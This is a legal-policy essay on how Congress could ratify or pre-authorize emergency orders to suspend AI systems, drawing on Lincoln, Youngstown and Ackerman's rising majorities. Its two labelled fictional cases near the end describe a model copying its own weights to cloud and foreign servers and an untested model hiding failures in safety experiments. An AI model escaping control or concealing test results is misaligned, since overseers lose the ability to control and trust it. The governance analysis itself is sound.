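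The AI Kill Switch Act gives the right to seek judicial review only to the company that received the order. Supporters can answer that judges will review each order, and more readily than if the President had made the finding, but that depends on the company choosing to sue. If it didn't, a hospital that lost a diagnostic tool would have no express right to challenge the order itself. A judge would decide only whether the Secretary had met the terms of the statute. Under the bill as introduced, no one would have to decide whether the order was still worth keeping six months later.

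## Ratifying emergency action afterwards

A legislature can also ratify an emergency measure after it has begun. The executive acts first, on doubtful legal authority or none, and a later statute makes the act lawful. This avoids the main difficulty with granting powers in advance, which is having to predict the emergency. But nobody can be sure the measure is valid until the statute passes, and by the time the legislature votes, it may find it hard to refuse.

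### Lincoln and the 80 days

When Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861, Congress was not in session. On 15 April President Abraham Lincoln called out 75,000 militia and summoned Congress for 4 July, 80 days later. A 1795 statute let him call the militia, but the legal authority for his next steps was less secure. On 19 April he ordered a blockade of southern ports. On 27 April he let the army suspend habeas corpus between Philadelphia and Washington, so that it could hold prisoners without a judge reviewing their detention. On 3 May he called for more than 42,000 volunteers to serve for three years and enlarged the regular army and navy, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies.

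Lincoln told Congress on 4 July that he had taken these measures "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that it would ratify them. He added that he believed Congress could have authorized everything he had done. The law professor Oren Gross points out in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that on other occasions Lincoln seemed to think necessity alone made his measures lawful, with no need for a later vote.

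In 1861, a joint resolution approving all of President Lincoln's main measures, including the suspension of habeas corpus, never reached a final vote. Instead, on 6 August, the last day of the session, Congress added a section to a bill that raised soldiers' pay. The section approved Lincoln's orders on the army, navy, militia and volunteers as if Congress had authorized them beforehand, but it did not mention habeas corpus. Congress did not authorize its suspension until March 1863.

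The vote on the pay bill was a poor test of what members thought. The Union had lost the first major battle of the war two weeks earlier, and the volunteers were already in the field. A member who doubted that their enlistment was legal would have had to vote against paying them.

The Supreme Court considered the blockade in the *Prize Cases* (1863). The navy had captured four ships before Congress first recognized the conflict by statute on 13 July 1861. Their owners argued that the captures were illegal, but lost by five votes to four. Justice Robert Grier reasoned mainly that the rebellion had already created a war, which the President could fight without waiting for Congress. He added that if the President had needed approval, the act of 6 August had completely cured the defect. Because the majority did not need this second point, the case is weaker support for ratification than its reputation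 suggests. The four dissenters denied that Congress could create a war after the fact to justify taking a ship.

### The rule and its limits

The modern rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Swayne & Hoyt v. United States* (1937). President Franklin Roosevelt had abolished the Shipping Board by executive order in 1933 and given its work to the Commerce Department. The Secretary of Commerce later stopped a group of steamship companies from charging $2 a ton more to customers who would not agree to ship only with them. The companies argued that the Secretary had no power over them because the President's order was invalid.

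The Court did not decide whether it was. Congress can generally ratify acts that it could have authorized, giving the force of law to official action that lacked authority at the time. Congress could have given the Secretary this work itself, so it could also approve his performance of it afterwards. It had done so through later statutes that funded the work and described it as belonging to his department.

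Congress cannot ratify an action that it had no power to authorize. In 1864 the army tried Lambdin Milligan, a civilian in Indiana, before a military commission and sentenced him to hang, although the ordinary courts were open. The Supreme Court freed him in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), and five justices said that even Congress could not have authorized the trial. A statute approving it afterwards would therefore not have made it lawful. Nor could a later vote validate an AI order that silenced a developer's criticism of the government or seized its data center without payment, because Congress and the President must both respect the rights involved.

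A retroactive law must also avoid injustice. The Court in *Swayne & Hoyt* distinguished a law that repairs a defect in administration from one that merely creates liabilities for finished transactions. The steamship companies had received a hearing and could appeal to a court, so ratification did not take away anything they were entitled to. A developer that had received a letter on a Friday evening with no specific evidence would have a better argument against ratification. The Constitution bans ex post facto laws, which make an act a crime after somebody has done it. If a company refused an order that had no legal basis, Congress could ratify the order later, but it could not make the earlier refusal a crime.

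Courts read ratifying statutes closely. After the United States took the Philippines from Spain, its officials collected duties there under a presidential order of 1898, and Congress ratified their actions in 1902. In *Lincoln v. United States* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the ratification covered only duties within the order's terms, which excluded those on American goods after the peace treaty took effect in April 1899. Congress tried again in 1906 with a statute that expressly legalized the duties. Importers were already suing for refunds, but the Court upheld the new statute in *United States v. Heinszen & Co.* (1907). If a developer obeyed an unlawful AI order and sued for its losses, Congress could end the case in the same way.

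### Steel, silence and money

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills, hours before a planned strike. Like Lincoln, he reported his action to Congress. He did so the next morning and again 12 days later, and promised to accept whatever Congress decided. Congress neither approved the seizure nor forbade it. On 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*.

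Truman had in effect offered Congress a disapproval rule. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in dissent, thought a President could preserve the situation until Congress acted. The majority did not accept silence as consent, partly because Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants when it wrote a law on major strikes in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson therefore treated the seizure as an act against the will of Congress.

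Silence may help a President more when there is no such history. Anderson explains that the executive draws on Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion in the same case to argue that Congress has accepted presidential wars by seldom objecting. One AI shutdown without a vote would not be the long, unbroken practice Frankfurter described, but a dozen over ten years might start to resemble it.

Congress can also approve a policy by paying for it, as it partly did in *Swayne & Hoyt*, where the later statutes mentioned the President's order. A general budget is much weaker evidence of approval. In *Ex parte Endo* (1944), the government held a Japanese American woman in a camp while admitting that she was loyal. The Court refused to treat the camp agency's funding as approval because nothing in the appropriation showed that Congress had meant to authorize the detention of loyal citizens.

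Inferring approval from funding is especially unfair in wartime, because members who oppose a war may still vote to supply the troops. Section 8(a) of the War Powers Resolution therefore bars inferring authority to fight from an appropriation or any other law, unless that law specifically authorizes the fighting and states that it is meant to satisfy the Resolution.

Section 8(a) is weak because one Congress cannot stop a later one from authorizing a war in some other way. In April 1999 a resolution supporting the air war over Kosovo failed in the House on a 213-213 tie. In May Congress passed emergency funding for the campaign, and Justice Department lawyers later concluded that this funding had authorized the bombing to continue past the 60-day limit. They treated section 8(a) as a guide to what Congress usually means, and concluded that a sufficiently clear appropriation could override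 it.

An AI statute should still contain a similar clause, under which a law that funds an agency confirms one of the agency's emergency orders only if the law names that order. Otherwise officials could wait for the next budget to pass and call it a confirming vote.

### Gross's case for breaking the law openly

Lawyers for Lincoln and Truman claimed that the President had legal authority, but Gross argues that officials should sometimes admit they have none. He wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001, about war, rebellion and terrorism, and set aside economic crises and natural disasters. Applying his argument to AI therefore extends it, although an AI system attacking power stations would be close to the cases he had in mind.

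Gross rejects two familiar approaches. The first is to hold officials to the ordinary law whatever happens, which he considers naive or hypocritical because officials will break that law in a serious enough crisis. The second is to bend the law to fit the crisis, through emergency statutes or generous interpretation. He argues that such changes tend to outlast the danger and spread into ordinary cases.

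Gross would instead keep the rule strict and let an official break it in an extreme case, provided that the official says so publicly and accepts the consequences. In his example, a police officer tortures a suspect to find a bomb in a crowded shopping mall. Gross would keep an absolute ban on torture, but he expects the officer to break it anyway and would leave the public to decide afterwards whether to punish or forgive. The officer might face dismissal, prosecution or a lawsuit. The legislature might instead pass an indemnity law, which protects an official from liability, or a jury might refuse to convict.

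The restraint comes from uncertainty, because an official who can't count on forgiveness will break the law only if the danger seems worth the personal risk. In 1799, Captain George Little of the US Navy seized a Danish ship sailing from a French port. President John Adams had ordered such seizures, but the statute covered only ships sailing to French ports. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held Little personally liable for damages. Congress repaid him in 1807, but he could not have known that it would when he seized the ship.

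Gross also thinks that openly admitting a breach damages the law less than stretching the law to justify it. He relies on Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the case on removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Jackson warned that a court which approves an unconstitutional order creates a principle that any later official can use. If a judge stretched the export-control laws to allow a halt to all AI training, every later President could rely on that ruling, but if the President instead admitted having no authority and Congress ratified only that halt, the next President would have to ask Congress to ratify any new one.

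### Disclosure, refusal and risk

The argument fails if the public never learns what the official did. Simon Chesterman (2007), in *Secrets and Lies*, notes that a public admission would amount to a confession in any later trial, so an official with no guarantee of approval has good reason to say nothing. He examines American use of harsh interrogation, secret detention and surveillance without warrants after 2001. Much of what the public learned about these practices came from journalists and lawsuits, and the administration either denied its conduct or claimed it was legal. Even Thomas Jefferson, one of Gross's models, was less open than the theory requires. He thought buying Louisiana in 1803 went beyond the Constitution, but he admitted this in a private letter.

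Officials could not hide the shutdown of a popular AI model, because its users would notice within minutes. They could more easily hide a demand that a developer hand over a copy of the model or let an agency read its users' conversations.

Refusal must also be a real possibility. Chesterman reports an objection from the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus, who expects a frightened public to approve too readily and officials to learn to rely on that approval. Gross concedes that the government now almost always pays when its officials are found liable. Elections are an even weaker check, because voters choose between parties for many reasons. Chesterman argues that nobody could sensibly read the Republican victory of 2004 as ratifying abuses of power, or the Democratic victory of 2006 as a demand for prosecutions. Still, a legislature can approve some measures and withhold approval from others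 even in a civil war, as Congress did when it left habeas corpus out of the act of 1861.

The idea that the official bears the risk is now the most outdated. In 1982 the Supreme Court barred damages suits against Presidents over their official acts, and in *Trump v. United States* (2024) it gave former Presidents at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for such acts. A President can also pardon subordinates for federal crimes. Whoever orders an AI shutdown from the White House would therefore face mainly political risk, and the company that has to obey would bear much of the financial risk.

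#### Further objections and Gross's replies

Christopher McCardle (2022), in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, objects that Gross allows legislatures, juries, prosecutors and voters all to ratify an act but gives no rule for when the matter is closed. His concern is for the people whom officials harm. A victim might win in court, but the legislature might then indemnify the official, which would take away much of the value of a public finding that the government had done wrong. McCardle would let the executive break a written law only if a court found the act consistent with fundamental constitutional principles.

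Dyzenhaus's own chapter, *The compulsion of legality* (2009), objects more broadly that a state which does not commit itself to governing through law in an emergency has two bad alternatives. It can put a veneer of legality over raw power, or it can accept that law does not ultimately constrain the government.

Gross had answered several of these points in 2003. He thinks that officials who admit breaking a rule acknowledge that it still applies, whereas reinterpreting the rule to permit anything destroys it. The duty to give reasons afterwards should also make officials more careful beforehand. Ratification need not stop victims from getting compensation, though McCardle's complaint is about recognition as well as money. Gross accepts that the public could approve something terrible, but replies that no constitution can protect liberty once the people have stopped caring about it. In a later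 chapter, *Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility* (2009), he again limits the model to extreme cases in which officials act openly and accept the possible consequences.

His reply about honesty is persuasive, but it assumes candor, which Chesterman has good reason to doubt. For AI, the theory is more useful for judging an official who has already acted without authority than for planning what officials should do, because a government that can foresee needing a power can ask the legislature for it.

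### Measures that nobody can undo

A vote against ratification has little effect if the measure can't be undone. The suspension of a model can be. If Congress declines to approve it, the developer can switch the model back on, though it will have lost revenue and perhaps some customers.

Suppose instead that officials order the destruction of every copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and needs to run. To restore the model, the developer would have to train it again, which could take months and an enormous amount of money. Releasing a secret is even harder to undo. Officials might publish details of a jailbreak to warn other companies, or give a copy of the weights to an allied government. No later vote could make attackers forget the technique or prove that the ally had deleted every copy.

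An official who intends to seek ratification should therefore choose a measure that Congress can reverse. This is easier with software than with most things, because officials can have every running copy deleted while a court or the developer keeps one copy offline. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies preserve a model they shut down.

Preserving a copy of the system is also risky, because somebody could steal it. If the system were spreading itself between servers, securing a copy could give it time to spread further. Destroying the system might then be justified, but the law should require much stronger evidence for destruction than for suspension, because no later vote can undo a mistaken destruction.

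### Whether to obey before the vote

A company that receives an order of doubtful legality has to decide what to do before anyone knows whether Congress will approve it.

| | Congress later ratifies the order | Congress does not ratify, and the order was unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| The company obeys | It loses sales and probably has no claim | It loses sales and may struggle to recover them |
| The company refuses | Congress cannot make the earlier refusal a crime, but people harmed by the model may sue | It was within its rights, but may still face lawsuits and official retaliation |

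The top right-hand case is the most unfair. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property, but courts seldom treat a temporary safety restriction as a taking. They have also generally required that the official had authority to act, although they sometimes interpret that authority broadly. A company could therefore lose its claim for compensation because the order was illegal.

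Most companies would probably obey anyway, as Anthropic did in June 2026 while disputing the evidence. Telephone companies also complied after 2001, when the government asked them to help with warrantless surveillance. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits when the program became public. In 2008 Congress let the Attorney General have these suits dismissed by certifying, among other things, that a company had acted on a written assurance that the program was lawful. The companies escaped liability, and the courts lost one of their best chances to decide whether the surveillance had been legal.

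An AI statute could settle these questions before any order arrives. It could bar customers from suing a company that obeys a written, signed order in good faith. Because only a signed order would bring this protection, companies would have a reason to refuse instructions by telephone, which leave no document for Congress to ratify or a court to review. Customers should keep the right to sue the government, so that a court can still decide whether the order was legal.

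Compensation is harder to design. A company that earns $10 billion a year from a model would lose about $490 million in sales during an 18-day shutdown. If the Treasury had to pay only when Congress refused to ratify, members could save the money by approving a bad order. A court should therefore decide whether the government owes compensation, however Congress votes. The risk of owing that much might deter officials from ordering a justified shutdown, so the statute could limit payment to proven costs and exclude lost profits.

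A company that refuses an emergency order should remain liable for harm that complying would have prevented. This would give it a reason to comply when its own engineers believed the danger was real. The engineers usually know more about the system than the officials do, though their employer has an interest in hearing that it is safe.

### Ratification and pre-authorization compared

| | Ratification | Pre-authorization |
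|---|---|---|
| Speed | Officials can act at once, but others may hesitate to obey | Officials can act at once, and companies can prepare |
| Legal certainty | None until a statute or court ruling | From the first hour, if the facts fit the trigger |
| Unforeseen cases | Any measure that Congress could have authorized | Only what the drafters described |
| Freedom to refuse | Congress can refuse by doing nothing, but events may leave it little choice | Wide before the law passes; afterwards the President can veto a repeal |

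In 1861, Lincoln relied on both existing statutory authority and later approval. His militia call rested on a statute, so it was lawful on the day he made it. The volunteers he called on 3 May waited 95 days for Congress to approve their enlistment, and the owners of ships seized under his blockade did not get a final ruling on its legality until March 1863.

Pre-authorization also lets Congress decide who must check the facts. Under the first militia laws of 1792, a President facing an insurrection had to attempt a peaceful solution and get a judge to certify that local law enforcement could not cope (Canaparo and Larkin, 2023, *The Constitution and Emergencies*). George Washington met these conditions before he sent militia against the Whiskey Rebellion, a tax revolt in Pennsylvania, in 1794. A President who acts first and seeks ratification later chooses which evidence to collect and whom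 to consult.

A President can sign either kind of order in minutes, so the difference in speed depends mostly on who else has to cooperate. A cloud company told to cut off a large customer will want to know whether the customer can sue, and its lawyers could spend a day on that question if no statute answers it. That delay would make the order useless against an attack that lasts 13 hours.

Ratification has the advantage when no statute fits the incident. In mid-July 2026, after agents of unknown origin had broken into Hugging Face, a President who wanted every large developer to pause its hacking tests would have had no law written for that purpose, and passing one would have taken too long to address the danger. A pause of a few days would also have been easy to reverse if Congress had refused to ratify it.

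The choice is hardest when officials want to take a drastic, irreversible step that nobody foresaw, such as destroying the only copy of a model. No statute grants the power to do it, and ratifying it afterwards would settle only who is liable and who pays.

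## Combining advance powers with a later vote: a worked procedure

Congress can combine the two approaches by granting a few reversible powers in advance that expire soon after use unless it votes to keep them. Officials then have clear authority in the first hours, and members decide whether the emergency continues. Satya Thallam, a former Senate aide, similarly argued to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in 2024 that Congress doesn't have to foresee every emergency, as long as it can have its say on each one.

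A model procedure for AI could work like this:

1. **Powers.** A statute lets the Secretary of Homeland Security act on a written emergency finding. If an AI system has escaped its developer's control or caused serious harm, the Secretary can suspend it and order cloud companies to isolate any copies. If a developer is using a system to build its successors before finishing the safety tests, the Secretary can only order a hold, which stops that use until the tests are done.
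2. **Report.** Within 24 hours, the Secretary sends Congress the finding, the evidence and any written dissent by government experts.
3. **Interim period.** The Secretary can use the listed powers but can't take any step that nobody could undo.
4. **Vote.** Both chambers vote on a joint resolution whose wording the statute fixes. Members can strike out powers or shorten the order. If the chambers approve different lists, each votes again on the powers that appear in both.
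5. **Lapse.** If no resolution has become law by the deadline, the powers end. Duties to keep records and to withhold dangerous files from publication last 30 days longer.
6. **Renewal.** A confirmed order lasts 60 days, and each renewal needs a new finding and another vote.

The hardest choices are how long the interim period lasts and how large a majority the vote requires. The best-known proposal would make both strict.

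### Majorities that rise with time

*The Emergency Constitution*, a 2004 article about terrorism by the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman, would let a President act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, and for two weeks at most if it isn't. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require 60% of the legislature, the following two months 70%, and every later extension 80%.

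If every member of Congress voted, majorities of 60%, 70% and 80% would require 261, 305 and 348 representatives, and 60, 70 and 80 senators. A President would need 80 senators after six or seven months. If an extension failed, the majority needed for a new emergency would fall by the same steps every two months. This would stop a government from escaping the 80% rule by declaring a new emergency the next day.

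Ackerman wanted to keep emergency rule from becoming normal. A President who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers with restraint. Members who fear looking weak can vote yes in the first week, when the measure would pass anyway, and refuse later. The opposition would also hold a majority on the oversight committees, which would have immediate access to all documents. The closest real example he found was South Africa, where an emergency lasts up to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority and can last up to three months, and any further extension needs 60%.

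#### Objections to the plan

The plan doesn't settle which powers an emergency would unlock. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) argue that powers fixed beforehand may not fit the crisis, but that if Congress waits until the days after an attack, it will choose them in a panic. They imagine hackers cutting off electricity in the northeastern states for a month in winter, which would call for quite different measures from a hunt for a bomber. The model procedure deals with part of this problem by listing several powers in advance and letting members strike out those they don't need.

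Tribe and Gudridge also doubt that rising majorities lead to moderation. They cite research on group decisions to argue that repeated votes may harden both sides and push undecided members toward the larger one, though they admit that nobody can know this beforehand. They don't think several months is short, either. If an attack came every five years and each brought six months of emergency, the country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule. AI incidents could happen much more often than every five years.

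A more basic objection is that the first vote may be a formality. *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, by the law professors Posner and Vermeule, compares the responses to the attacks of 2001 and the bank failures of 2008. It concludes that legislators in a serious crisis have no real choice but to give the executive sweeping powers, because the public demands action and members know how little they understand. Yet by Posner and Vermeule's own account, Congress pushed back substantially on the details in 2001, although it gave the administration most of what it asked for. In the first week of an AI emergency, members may be more willing to trim an order than to reject it, so the right to strike out individual powers is valuable.

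Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argued that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own remedy, because politicians who gain from panic have little reason to pass a law that restrains them. Posner and Vermeule, in *Inside or Outside the System?*, later described the general mistake of blaming a problem on officials' selfish motives and then relying on the same officials to solve it out of public spirit.

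This objection is weaker for AI. Presidents do not yet have a clear power to shut down a dangerous system, so one might accept a deadline to get it. Members of Congress also don't know which party will hold the White House in ten years, so even selfish ones have some reason to want a limit.

### What a statute can do without an amendment

Ackerman wrote in an essay on the Center for American Progress website that almost nothing in his plan would need a formal constitutional amendment. He is clearly right about most of the plan. Congress can pass a statute that ends powers on a set date, makes officials share evidence and requires a joint resolution for each extension. Each chamber can also give the opposition more seats on a committee, although it could later take them back.

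The rising majorities are legally doubtful because the Constitution requires more than a simple majority for a few acts, such as approving treaties and overriding vetoes, and it is unclear whether Congress can add to the list by statute. Ackerman defends his version on the narrow ground that it would apply to suspending habeas corpus, which the Constitution allows only in a rebellion or invasion. He argues that a rule that makes Congress cautious about such an exceptional power is easier to defend than one covering its everyday work, such as a House rule he had opposed that required a 60% vote for tax increases.

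That defense doesn't extend to AI, because an order to suspend a model would rest on Congress's ordinary powers, such as the power to regulate commerce. The rule would also be easy to override. If 55 senators and a majority of the House passed an extension and the President signed it, the extension would be law, and a court would probably enforce it even if an earlier statute had required 60 votes in the Senate. Ackerman concedes that a simple majority could repeal his whole framework, but he relies on the political embarrassment of doing so during a crisis to deter it.

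The rising majorities are also less necessary for AI orders. Ackerman designed this requirement mainly for mass detention, where innocent people suffer more with each month. He treats disaster relief differently, because speed matters most and the people who lose property are unlikely to be political enemies. Most AI orders would resemble disaster relief in this respect, though a President might well regard a particular developer as an enemy.

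The model procedure therefore keeps a simple majority and makes the powers shrink instead. Each renewal would have to cover less than the one before, unless the Secretary explained in the new finding why it could not. An order that first suspended a whole model might, after 60 days, suspend only its hacking abilities. A fixed final date would be simpler, but Ackerman criticizes Poland's constitution for having one. It allows an emergency to last 90 days, with a single extension of 60. The emergency must then end, and a government still facing the danger might break the law.

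A review in The New York Review of Books pointed out that his plan would not stop officials from using other legal powers instead. An AI statute would need the ban on switching to other statutes to prevent this.

### Choosing the numbers

| Choice | One option | Alternative | Model procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim period | 7 days: ends a weak order before the developer has made many concessions | 30 days: leaves time to test the system | 14 days for suspending and isolating systems, 30 for a hold |
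| Unit of time | Calendar days: everyone knows the end date | Session days: members are sure to have time to meet | Calendar days, with automatic recall |
| Majority | Simple: legally safe, and a minority can't end a needed order | Rising: makes long emergencies difficult | Simple, with powers that shrink |
| Acts barred before the vote | Irreversible acts only: officials can still order a pause across the industry | All orders covering more than one company: limits the damage from a mistake | Irreversible acts, and seizing data centers |
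| Declaring again | No second order on the same circumstances in that President's term: stops evasion | A second order based on new facts: lets officials respond if the danger returns | New facts only, with a vote within 7 days |
| Renewal | Every year: takes little of Congress's time | Every 60 days: forces officials to keep justifying the order | Every 60 days |

The procedure would bar seizing data centers and any act that a later vote could not undo, such as destroying the last copy of a model. Barring every order that covers several companies would protect the industry better, but it would have ruled out a pause in mid-July 2026, when nobody knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

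The model should borrow the ARTICLE ONE Act's clause that a vote to approve an emergency does not add to the President's legal powers. Members who vote yes in the first two weeks would then continue an order without curing its legal defects, and a developer could still challenge it in court. The bill allows 30 days before a vote on each further power the President invokes during an approved emergency, so officials could keep adding powers in stages. The model would instead require a vote on any added power within seven days.

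### What members need to judge an AI finding

The ARTICLE ONE Act would require the President to send Congress a written report with each declaration, describing the circumstances, expected duration, planned actions and estimated cost. Members judging an AI finding would also need to know how officials identified the system and whether anyone independent had reproduced the dangerous behavior. The report should also explain what a milder order would have achieved. Part of this evidence would be secret, because other people can use logs of an attack to learn how to repeat it.

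The 2002 votes on war with Iraq show how a classified report can fail. US intelligence agencies took about three weeks to write a roughly 90-page estimate of Iraqi weapons, which reached Congress ten days before the votes. The State Department's intelligence office dissented from the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but a shorter public version left out that dissent. According to later press accounts, only about six senators read past the five-page summary.

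An AI report should open with a two-page summary that gives the finding and the dissent equal space. The public version should also include the dissent, except for any details that would help an attacker. If the experts agree, they should sign a statement saying so, so that members know the absence of a dissent means agreement.

Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so it would need a small permanent group of engineers with security clearances who could examine the logs and question the developer on the first day. Hiring them after an incident would take too long.

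Members' own time is less of a problem. Classified briefings for a whole chamber usually last an hour or so, and harder subjects take longer. A rough estimate for one representative is:

- one hour to read the summary and about ten pages of evidence
- three hours for two briefings, one by officials and one by the developer and any dissenting experts
- one hour with technical staff
- two hours of floor debate, the House limit in the ARTICLE ONE Act

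That makes seven hours, or one long working day. Anyone who read a 90-page file at two minutes a page would need three more hours. Four engineers working ten hours a day for three days would put in 120 hours and might still have only a provisional answer.

The evidence takes much longer to produce. It took about two weeks in the June dispute and more than six weeks after the July attack, so members could hold a well-organized vote within a week and still know very little.

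### Invented case one: a model copies itself

This case and the next are fictional. Both assume that the model procedure is in force in 2027.

| Date | What happens | Who holds the power to act |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 2 a.m. | A model copies its weights to servers at two cloud companies | The developer and the cloud companies, but none of them has noticed |
| 7 a.m. | The developer notices, stops its own system and calls the government | The developer over its system, the cloud companies over the copies |
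| 10 a.m. | The Secretary makes a finding and orders the companies to isolate the copies | The Secretary, for up to 14 days |
| 3 p.m. | The second company complies | The Secretary |
| Thursday 4 March | Engineers find a third copy on a server abroad | The server's owner and the foreign government |
| Friday 12 March | The owner deletes the third copy | The Secretary over the copies in the United States |
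| Tuesday 16 March | Last day for a confirming resolution to become law | Congress and the President |

Congress had no useful part in the first 13 hours. The procedure first failed between 2 a.m. and 7 a.m., when nobody knew the model had escaped, and a vote could not have helped with that. It failed again on Thursday, because an American order couldn't reach the foreign server.

The AI Kill Switch Act would cover part of this case, because it counts a system that gets hold of its own weights without permission as a loss of control, unless this happens in a structured test. But the Secretary could send an order only to the company responsible for the system, not to a cloud company that rented the system a server. The model procedure names cloud companies for that reason.

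With a seven-day interim period and Congress in session, the powers would end on 9 March. Members could attend briefings on Thursday and Friday, the House could vote on Monday and the Senate on Tuesday, and the President could sign that night. The resolution would probably pass easily, as Posner and Vermeule would predict, but the third copy would still be running and nobody could rule out a fourth. With 30 days, the deadline would be 1 April. The Secretary could withdraw the order after 12 March, and Congress might never vote. The 14-day deadline falls four days after the last known copy disappears, when members would know much more and the order would probably still be in force.

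A seven-day deadline is barely long enough during a recess. Suppose the model escapes on Tuesday 3 August, at the start of the summer break. A recall on the fifth day would bring members back on Sunday 8 August, two days before the deadline, and a few canceled flights could delay the vote long enough for the order to lapse. A 30-day period would also be too short without a recall, because it would run out on 2 September and Congress would normally return on 7 September, after Labor Day.

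Now suppose Congress is in session, the interim period is seven days, and the House confirms the order but the Senate rejects it by 51 votes to 49. The Secretary's powers end on 9 March. The developer and both cloud companies would almost certainly keep the copies isolated, since none of them wants an escaped model running. If a fourth copy appeared on 10 March at a company that refused to cooperate, the Secretary would need a new finding. The procedure allows one, because the copy is a new fact, but drafting it would take a few hours, and the model could copy itself again in that time.

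### Invented case two: research outruns the safety tests

In the second fictional case, a developer's AI agents do most of the research on its next models. A full set of safety tests takes 21 days, and the developer can test only one model at a time.

| Date | What happens | Who holds the power to act |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 12 April | A new research model appears every 21 days, and the tests keep up | The developer |
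| 26 April | New models appear every 14 days, and an untested one starts doing research | The developer |
| 10 May | New models appear every 7 days, so the developer can test only one in three | The developer; Congress could pass a law but has heard nothing |
| 24 May | Government evaluators find the backlog, and the Secretary orders a hold | The Secretary, for up to 30 days |
| 14 June | The developer finishes testing the first model under the hold | The Secretary |
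| 23 June | Last day for a confirming resolution to become law | Congress and the President |

Nobody has died and no system has escaped, so Ackerman would not allow an emergency here. He requires an actual attack, because security services can always produce a secret report of some danger. The AI Kill Switch Act would not clearly allow one either, since it requires an incident that has already occurred. The model procedure does allow a hold, but only on a fact that outsiders can check. Here, that fact is that the developer has put a system to work before finishing its tests. The hold doesn't affect the models the public uses.

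A seven-day interim period works badly here even with Congress in session. The deadline would be 31 May, Memorial Day, and members would normally leave town by Friday 28 May. They would have four days to settle a dispute among experts, with no test results. Some would vote yes out of fear and others no because nothing had happened. A 30-day period would give them nine days between the first test result and the deadline. But at one new model a week, the hold would keep about four more models out of research while foreign competitors carried on.

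If the Secretary ordered the hold on Monday 2 August, during the recess, a seven-day period would end on 9 August. A recall on the fifth day would bring members back on a Saturday, with two days left and no new information. With a 30-day period, the hold would last until 1 September and the first result would arrive on 23 August. A recall on the fifth day would be too early to consider that result, so for holds the statute should bring members back on the 22nd day.

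The two periods differ most when the chambers disagree. Suppose the Senate confirms the hold by 52 votes to 48 on 27 May and the House rejects it by 220 to 212. Under the seven-day rule, the untested models resume work on 1 June. On 14 June the test shows that one of them has been hiding failures in safety experiments. The Secretary can order a second hold because the result is new, but the model has had two more weeks to influence the design of its successors, and no order can undo that. Under the 30-day rule, both chambers could vote again after 14 June, knowing the result. If the House still refused, the hold would end on 23 June, and the procedure would provide no remedy if the House was wrong.

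The worst failure came in the four weeks between 26 April, when the first untested model started work, and the finding. During that time, the developer alone decided whether to continue. Tribe and Gudridge complain that emergency laws grant broad powers for short periods when the country may need "narrow but constant power", and that criticism fits this case well. If a permanent rule had required developers to tell Congress whenever they used an untested model for research, members would have had 58 days before the deadline instead of 30, and could have used the first four weeks to hold hearings and draft an ordinary law.
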